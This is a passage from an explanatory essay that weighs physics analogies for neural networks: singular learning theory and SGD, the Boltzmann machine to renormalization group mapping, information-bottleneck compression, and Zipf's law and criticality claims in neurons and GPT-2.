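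Ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions. As Sadrtdinov and colleagues pointed out, the noise vanishes at the optimum when a network can fit every example. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that one can choose the learning rate and batch size so that SGD approximately samples from a posterior, but engineers usually choose them to get a good model quickly.

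SGD might still find the same solutions as Bayesian sampling for other reasons. For each experiment in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks, all of which classified the training examples perfectly. They counted how often the networks gave each set of answers to new examples, and compared these frequencies with estimates of each set's posterior probability. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the sets of answers SGD found most often generally had a high posterior probability. Smaller differences depended on settings such as the batch size.

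This result could easily have been different, and it is the best evidence here that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. But each task had only two possible answers, and the researchers estimated the posterior with a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They mention that Wenzel and others found larger differences when sampling from the posteriors of finite networks. The comparison also concerns the networks' answers rather than their weights, so it gives little information about the order in which a network passes through different solutions. A network with only 18 weights, like the one with the pentagon, may also get stuck more easily than a wide one.

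### Does a low coefficient mean a simple solution?

Joar Skalse, who worked on that study with Mingard, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise (do well on new examples). A low λ means a solution is easy for a particular network to represent, but the solution need not be simple or plausible in any other sense.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the point with a network that has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

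output = w⁸ × (simple rule) + (1 − w⁸) × (random lookup table)

For any w below 0.3, w⁸ is less than 0.0001, so the output is almost exactly the lookup table. The output is equally close to the simple rule only when w is above about 0.99999. The lookup table has a λ of 1/16 and the simple rule ½, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. Lau and colleagues agree with Skalse that explaining the simplicity of trained networks by their low λ alone would be tautological. They consider the example contrived and suspect that λ matters for SGD too, but write that its role is "only rigorously established for Bayesian learning".

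In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory thinks it comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all. The defender concedes that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse and the defender agree that the theory is probably more useful for understanding sudden changes in training.

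A professor at the University of Amsterdam replies that the theory does address generalisation. With enough data, a Bayesian's average extra loss on new examples is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a λ of 30 and 20,000 training examples, that is 0.0015. Skalse responds to such results that many learning methods generalise well with unlimited data, so theorems about that limit can't explain why neural networks do so well with limited data.

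Nobody knows how much data the formula needs. Suppose the extra loss is w⁴ + 0.0001 × w². Very close to the minimum, the second term is larger, so λ is ½. But until there are about 100 million examples, the first term matters more, and the free energy grows as if λ were ¼. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that such errors could be enormous in networks with many weights. The defender thinks experiments should settle the question and points to the pentagon and hexagon, where the formula worked with a few hundred examples.

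### What supports each claim about training?

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| As data grow, the posterior can move suddenly to a solution with a lower loss and a higher λ | Theorem for large n, and an experiment on one tiny network |
| SGD tends to find answers with a high posterior probability | Experiments on small tasks with two possible answers |
| Training settings that improve accuracy also lower λ | Experiments on one image classifier |
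| Changes in λ coincide with changes in what a network can do | Experiments on small networks, with weaker support in a large one |
| Networks learn in stages because their free energy changes | Analogy |

Researchers could test whether the analogy predicts what training finds by varying the number of examples instead of the training time. In the crossover example, they could train many networks to the end on datasets ranging from 5,000 to 40,000 examples. If free energy determines where training ends, nearly all the networks with fewer than 19,000 examples should reach the solution with a loss of 0.110, and nearly all those with more than 21,000 should reach the one with a loss of 0.100. If the switch happens far from 20,000 examples, or moves when researchers change the learning rate or the starting weights, the theorem still holds for the posterior but does not predict what SGD will find.

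## Why did some exact mappings and physical signatures mislead?

In 2014 two physicists proved that restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network, obey the same equations as the variational renormalization group, a method for describing a physical system at larger scales by removing fine detail. The proof was correct, but a network can obey those equations without doing anything like renormalization. When researchers measured trained networks, they found that the networks only partly resembled the method.

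The method is the *renormalization group* (RG), which physicists use to work out how a system with many parts looks at larger and larger scales. They often test it on the *Ising model*, a simplified magnet made of spins on a grid. Each spin is +1 or −1, and neighbours tend to have the same value, but less so at higher temperatures. To *coarse-grain* the grid, we replace each block of four spins with one spin set to the majority value. We then find the temperature that would produce a grid like the new one, and repeat.

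For a single line of spins, the calculation is short. If J is the strength of the tendency to agree, the average product of two neighbouring spins is tanh J, and the average product of two spins that are two places apart is (tanh J)². If we drop every other spin, the remaining neighbours used to be two places apart, so their new strength J′ satisfies

tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

When J starts at 1, the average product falls from 0.76 to 0.58, then 0.34, then 0.11, so from far enough away the line looks like a series of independent coin tosses.

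Each round of coarse-graining makes a two-dimensional grid look hotter and more random if it starts above a critical temperature of 2.269 (in the model's usual units), and colder and more orderly if it starts below. At the critical temperature, the grid looks much the same at every scale. Near that temperature, the *correlation length*, the distance over which spins tend to agree, is proportional to 1/|T − 2.269|^ν, where T is the temperature and ν is exactly 1. Researchers can check a network against these numbers.

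### An exact mapping to neural networks

A *restricted Boltzmann machine* is a network with visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. Each unit is on or off, and connections run only between visible and hidden units. The machine gives each combination of unit states an energy E(v, h) and a Gibbs probability e^(−E)/Z. Training adjusts the connections until the probabilities of the visible units match the data. Engineers can stack several machines, so that the hidden units of one supply the data for the next.

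Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, compared these machines with a version of RG devised by Leo Kadanoff. In Kadanoff's version, a physicist chooses a function C(v, h) that ties the coarse spins h to the original spins v. If H(v) is the energy of the original spins, the energy H′ of the coarse spins follows from

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ e^(C(v, h) − H(v))

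where the sum runs over all arrangements of v. The mapping consists of choosing

C(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

The two H(v) terms then cancel, which leaves the sum of e^(−E(v, h)) over v. This sum is the machine's probability for h multiplied by Z, so the hidden units have exactly the energy that Kadanoff's formula gives to the coarse spins.

We worked out C from E, so this step cannot fail. Mehta and Schwab note that the result holds for any Boltzmann machine, whatever the form of its energy. That includes one with random connections.

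For its transformation to be exact, Kadanoff's method also requires e^C to sum to 1 over all arrangements of h for every v, and this condition can fail. Mehta and Schwab show that a machine meets this condition if it reproduces the distribution of the data perfectly. Critics objected in 2016 that a transformation can preserve the free energy without preserving the distribution. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed but replied that the mapping relies on the stronger condition on e^C and that the critics' counterexample violates it.

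The condition does rule out badly trained machines. But all it requires is that e^C be a set of probabilities for h given v, and any rule for choosing h provides that. Suppose two visible spins agree 80% of the time, and we choose one hidden spin in three different ways:

| Rule for the hidden spin | Average product of the hidden spin and the first visible spin |
|---|---|
| Copy the first visible spin | 1 |
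| Follow the majority, and toss a coin if there is a tie | 0.8 |
| Always toss a coin | 0 |

The visible spins have the right distribution under every rule, and the hidden spin is +1 half the time. All three rules meet the condition exactly, although a coin toss contains no information about the magnet.

*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2020; first posted in 2019) made a general version of this objection. It multiplied the correct distribution for the visible units by the correct distribution for the hidden units, which makes the two layers independent. The product still satisfies the equations that Mehta and Schwab matched, because those equations only determine how each layer behaves by itself. They don't determine how the layers are related, and coarse-graining is a relation between layers.

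Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, had already observed that this kind of coarse-graining is exact whatever rule one uses. A good rule leaves the coarse spins with a simple energy, in which only a few nearby spins affect one another, so that a physicist can repeat the procedure. The mapping does not require the rule to do this. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, since a loose enough definition of a match let every algorithm fit every network.

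### What the trained machines did

Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of machines on Ising grids of 40 by 40 spins, slightly above the critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Hidden units learned to respond to compact patches of the grid, with larger patches in higher layers, although nothing in the network's design specified which spins were neighbours. This is better evidence than the mapping, because the patches might not have appeared. But the training penalised connections, and neighbouring spins carry much the same information, so these two facts alone might explain why a unit with few connections would respond to a patch.

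De Mello Koch and colleagues looked for the same patches by measuring the average product of each hidden unit and each visible spin. They found patches much like those that block averaging produces, though some units responded to more than one patch. When they measured temperatures, three rounds of real coarse-graining gave roughly 2.3, 4.8 and 11, about a doubling each time. In a stack of three trained machines, the temperature jumped to a high value and then stopped rising. When the input grids were at 2.7, the third layer was cooler than the second.

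Grids at a temperature of 2 gave the same jump. Under RG, a grid that starts below the critical temperature should become colder with each step, as it did in Koch-Janusz and Ringel's simulations. The network made these grids hotter instead, which is harder to excuse than a change of the wrong size.

Taylor (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, estimated the critical exponent ν for each layer. Real coarse-graining gave 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, close to the true value of 1, while the trained machines gave 1.17, 0.73 and 0. The first layer's 1.17 was nearly correct only because errors cancelled, since the measurements did not lie close to the fitted curve. All these estimates are rough, because the grids were small and direct simulations run for comparison gave values from 1.18 to 1.93. Taylor leaves open whether a description with more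 than one kind of coupling would reveal a better match.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel explain why we shouldn't expect training a Boltzmann machine to match the renormalization group (RG) in general. A Boltzmann machine is trained to reproduce the data, including details that matter only over short distances, whereas RG keeps what matters over long distances. They tested this on the *dimer model*, which describes the ways to cover a grid with dominoes. At large scales, what matters in this model is something like an electric field, which describes how the arrangement varies across the grid, rather than the individual dominoes. Standard training found different features, and they concluded that ordinary Boltzmann machines "do not generally perform RG".

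They then trained the network's hidden units to carry as much information as possible about spins further away. The hidden units came to represent the electric fields and not the pairs of extra spins they had added as short-range noise. On the Ising model, the method located the critical temperature to within 1% and gave a ν of 1.0 ± 0.15. So a network can carry out RG if it is trained to keep the right information.

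Gong and Xia (2022) revived the claim of equivalence in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*. They prove that, with the best possible weights, the coupling in a network's output approaches a fixed point of RG for a line of spins, and they conclude that training is equivalent to RG. But a shared endpoint is weak evidence, because coarse-graining a line of spins with any finite coupling J ends at zero coupling, and a network that outputs coin tosses has zero coupling too. A stronger test would compare the couplings at each step.

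RG can still be useful for calculations about networks. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola and Helias, 2025) applies it to learning curves, which show how error falls as data grow. The paper sorts changes to a simple network into those that matter with large amounts of data and those that don't, and it states where its version of RG departs from the usual one. Its claim is about error rates, so it doesn't require any layer to coarse-grain its input.

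### Two phases in the information plane

The second case began with a measurement of *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. If a layer T sorts eight equally likely inputs X into two equal groups, the mutual information between them, I(X; T), is 1 bit. If the layer gives each input different activations, it is 3 bits.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe the motivation. An input such as a photograph contains a huge number of values, so a practical method should summarise it in a smaller T that still predicts the answer Y. The *information bottleneck* makes this precise by looking for the T that minimises

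I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. We can plot each layer of a network as a point on the *information plane*, with I(X; T) on the horizontal axis and I(T; Y) on the vertical axis.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed these points during training. Their networks classified 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, and most layers used tanh activations. The layers gained information about the answer for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. The researchers called these stages fitting and compression. They attributed compression to the noise in SGD and believed that compression was largely why the networks did not overfit.

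These claims about a cause and its effects could both be false, but testing them requires I(X; T) to be measurable. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If all 4,096 patterns give different activations in some layer, I(X; T) for that layer is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, whether the network's weights are trained or random. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X; T) is usually infinite.

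Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, which gave them mutual information values that changed during training. They knew that exact mutual information doesn't measure how complicated a deterministic rule is, and they proposed adding a little noise to fix this. Binning has a similar effect because it treats nearby activations as the same. But the network passes the unbinned activations to the next layer.

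Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented in 2018, show what binning does to a single neuron. Its input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its activation is tanh(wx). With 30 bins, the information depends on the weight w:

| Weight w | Information about the input (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
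| 10 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.15 |

At a weight of 0.1, the activations stay close to zero and occupy only a few bins. At a weight of 1, they spread over all 30. At 100, nearly all of them are so close to −1 or 1 that they fall into the two outermost bins, and the binned value indicates little more than whether x was positive. The measured information therefore rises and then falls as the weight grows during training. But the neuron loses no information about x, because different inputs give different activations at every weight.

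The result changes if the neuron uses *ReLU*, which replaces negative results with zero. Half the inputs then give exactly zero, and the outputs for the rest spread further apart as the weight grows. With bins of the same width, each tenfold increase in a large weight adds about 1.7 bits. Saxe and colleagues found the same contrast in whole networks. Their tanh networks compressed, but the ReLU layers in their other networks did not, including in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and measured by another method.

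They also tested whether the random noise of SGD causes compression and whether compression leads to generalisation. Training on all the data at once removes that noise, but compression was about the same. Some networks generalised without compressing, and others compressed without generalising. When they added inputs that had nothing to do with the answer, the layers did lose information about those inputs, but during fitting rather than in a separate phase afterwards.

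Rescaling a ReLU network also shows that the binned value isn't a property of what the network has learned. If we double all the weights and biases into a layer and halve the weights out of it, the network gives the same output for every input, so it generalises equally well, but the layer's activations cover twice as many bins.

### Replies and exact measurements

The original authors replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) includes a later version of the work with Tishby, which still reports two phases and layers close to the theoretical limit. Other estimates disagree with one another. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*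 (2023) studied networks with real noise in their layers, where mutual information is finite, and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of phases also seemed to differ between layers.

Researchers have since avoided estimating mutual information by *quantising* networks, which means allowing each activation only a limited number of values (256 with 8 bits). Because the rounding was then part of the network, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. All the layers had a fitting phase, and the output layer always compressed. Whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the activation function.

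A quantised tanh network really can lose information when its activations cluster at the ends of their range, so the 2017 curves were not just an artefact of the binning. But Saxe and colleagues were right that not all networks compress. The exact measurements also don't support the claim that compression explains why networks do well on new examples, since networks that don't compress do well on them too.

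### Zipf's law as a sign of a critical point

In the third case, both the equations and the measurements were right. The most common word in a long English text appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. This pattern is *Zipf's law*, in which an item's probability is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In 2010 Thierry Mora and William Bialek argued that the same pattern in biological data, such as the activity of nerve cells in the retina, is a sign of a critical point.

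The argument starts from the step that we used for the commuters, which is to define the energy of each state as E = −log P. Under Zipf's law, the state with rank r has probability A/r for some constant A, so

E = log r − log A

The rank of a state is the number of states that are at least as probable, which is the number with an energy of E or less. In physics, the logarithm of that number is an entropy, S(E). So Zipf's law is equivalent to

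S(E) = E + log A

which is a straight line with a slope of 1.

To see why a physicist would find this striking, suppose we could change the temperature, T. Each state near energy E would have a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), and there are about e^S(E) such states, so their total probability would be proportional to e^(S(E) − E/T). In an ordinary large system, S(E) curves so that the exponent has a single peak, and the energy stays close to that peak. If S(E) is a straight line with a slope of 1, the exponent is flat at T = 1, and all energies are equally likely. At any lower temperature the lowest energies are the most likely, and at any higher temperature the highest are.

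If Zipf's law holds for all 2^N patterns of activity in N neurons, the energy is spread evenly over a range of about 0.69 × N, and its variance is about 0.04 × N². For independent neurons, the variance grows only in proportion to N. Under Zipf's law, the specific heat per neuron, which is proportional to the variance divided by N, therefore rises without limit as we record from more neurons. That is a standard signature of a critical point, and here it appears at exactly T = 1, which makes the neurons look tuned to that point.

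### The same law from a hidden variable

David Schwab (who also worked on the RG mapping), Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta showed in 2014 that no tuning is necessary. Suppose N neurons respond to the brightness of a scene but don't influence one another, so that at a given brightness each is independently active with probability q. The brightness varies in such a way that q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Recordings of the neurons made without knowing the brightness then have the same statistics as N tosses of a coin of unknown bias.

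With every bias equally likely, the number of active neurons is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N. If M patterns have exactly k active neurons, they share a probability of 1/(N + 1) equally, so

probability of each pattern = 1 / ((N + 1) × M)

If ten neurons are equally likely to have any number active from 0 to 10, the all-silent pattern has a probability of 1/11, and each of the 252 patterns with five active neurons has a probability of 1/2,772. When M patterns have the same number of active neurons, each has an energy (negative log probability) of log M plus a constant, and their entropy is log M. Entropy therefore rises with energy at a slope of 1, which is Zipf's law apart from corrections that matter less as the number of neurons, N, grows. The variance of the energy is about 0.035 × N² for large N, so the specific heat per neuron, which is this variance divided by N, grows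 without limit.

There is no critical point here, since the neurons don't interact. If the brightness never changed, the law would disappear, because almost all the patterns that occur would have nearly the same energy per neuron. The hidden variable doesn't have to be spread evenly, because in a large population the number of patterns changes so steeply with k that any broad distribution of q gives nearly the same line.

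Laurence Aitchison, Nicola Corradi and Peter Latham gave a simpler and more general version of the argument in 2016 and tested it on data. For words, the hidden variable can be the part of speech. Nouns, verbs and other classes don't each follow Zipf's law, but a mixture of them does.

Defenders of criticality could also point to *avalanches*, the bursts in which neural activity often comes. Their sizes and durations follow power laws, and the exponents obey a relation predicted by the theory of critical points. In 2023 Mia Morrell, Nemenman and Audrey Sederberg simulated neurons driven by a few hidden variables that change over time. They found avalanches with the same power laws over a broad range of settings, without fine-tuning. The range was broader with several hidden variables than with one slow variable.

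Brains may still be critical, but we should expect these signatures either way whenever a shared influence varies widely. A better experiment would hold the shared influence fixed, for example by showing an animal the same image many times, and check whether the signature remains. If it disappears, changes in the image were probably producing it.

### Critical points in language models

Similar claims exist for language models. In 2024, Kai Nakaishi, Yoshihiko Nishikawa and Koji Hukushima varied the softmax temperature of GPT-2, which repeats itself at low temperatures and becomes incoherent at high ones. They reported a phase transition in between, where statistical quantities diverge. At the transition, correlations within a text fall as a power of the distance between words, as they do in human writing.

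The power law alone is weak evidence of a critical point. GPT-2 learned to imitate human writing at a temperature of 1, so if human writing has correlations that fall slowly with distance, a good imitation will have them near that temperature. A hidden variable, such as the subject being discussed, could produce them in human writing. Suppose each text's subject has a fixed chance of changing at every word, and across texts this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the subject is still the same after d words then averages exactly 1/(d + 1). A correlation that depends on the subject would follow this power law even though nothing in the texts is near a critical point.

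But besides looking for a power law at one setting, Nakaishi and colleagues varied the temperature and looked for a sudden change, which a hidden subject wouldn't by itself explain. A peak in some quantity can indicate a true transition only if it grows with the size of the system. Even a choice between two words whose scores differ by 1 has a specific heat that peaks, at a temperature of 0.42. A peak alone therefore isn't enough, just as a largest step between layers wasn't enough to establish a critical depth.

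The apparent transition in a model like GPT-2 could become exact only in the limit of an endless context. The model chooses each token based on at most the previous 1,024, so it has a finite number of possible contexts, and at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of coming next. In such a system, long-run averages change smoothly with temperature and correlations eventually fall exponentially, though the exponential decay could take far more text to appear than anyone will generate. Researchers could train otherwise identical models with contexts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and check whether the change becomes steeper according to one formula. If it is equally steep in all three, it is a gradual change from repetitive to incoherent text.
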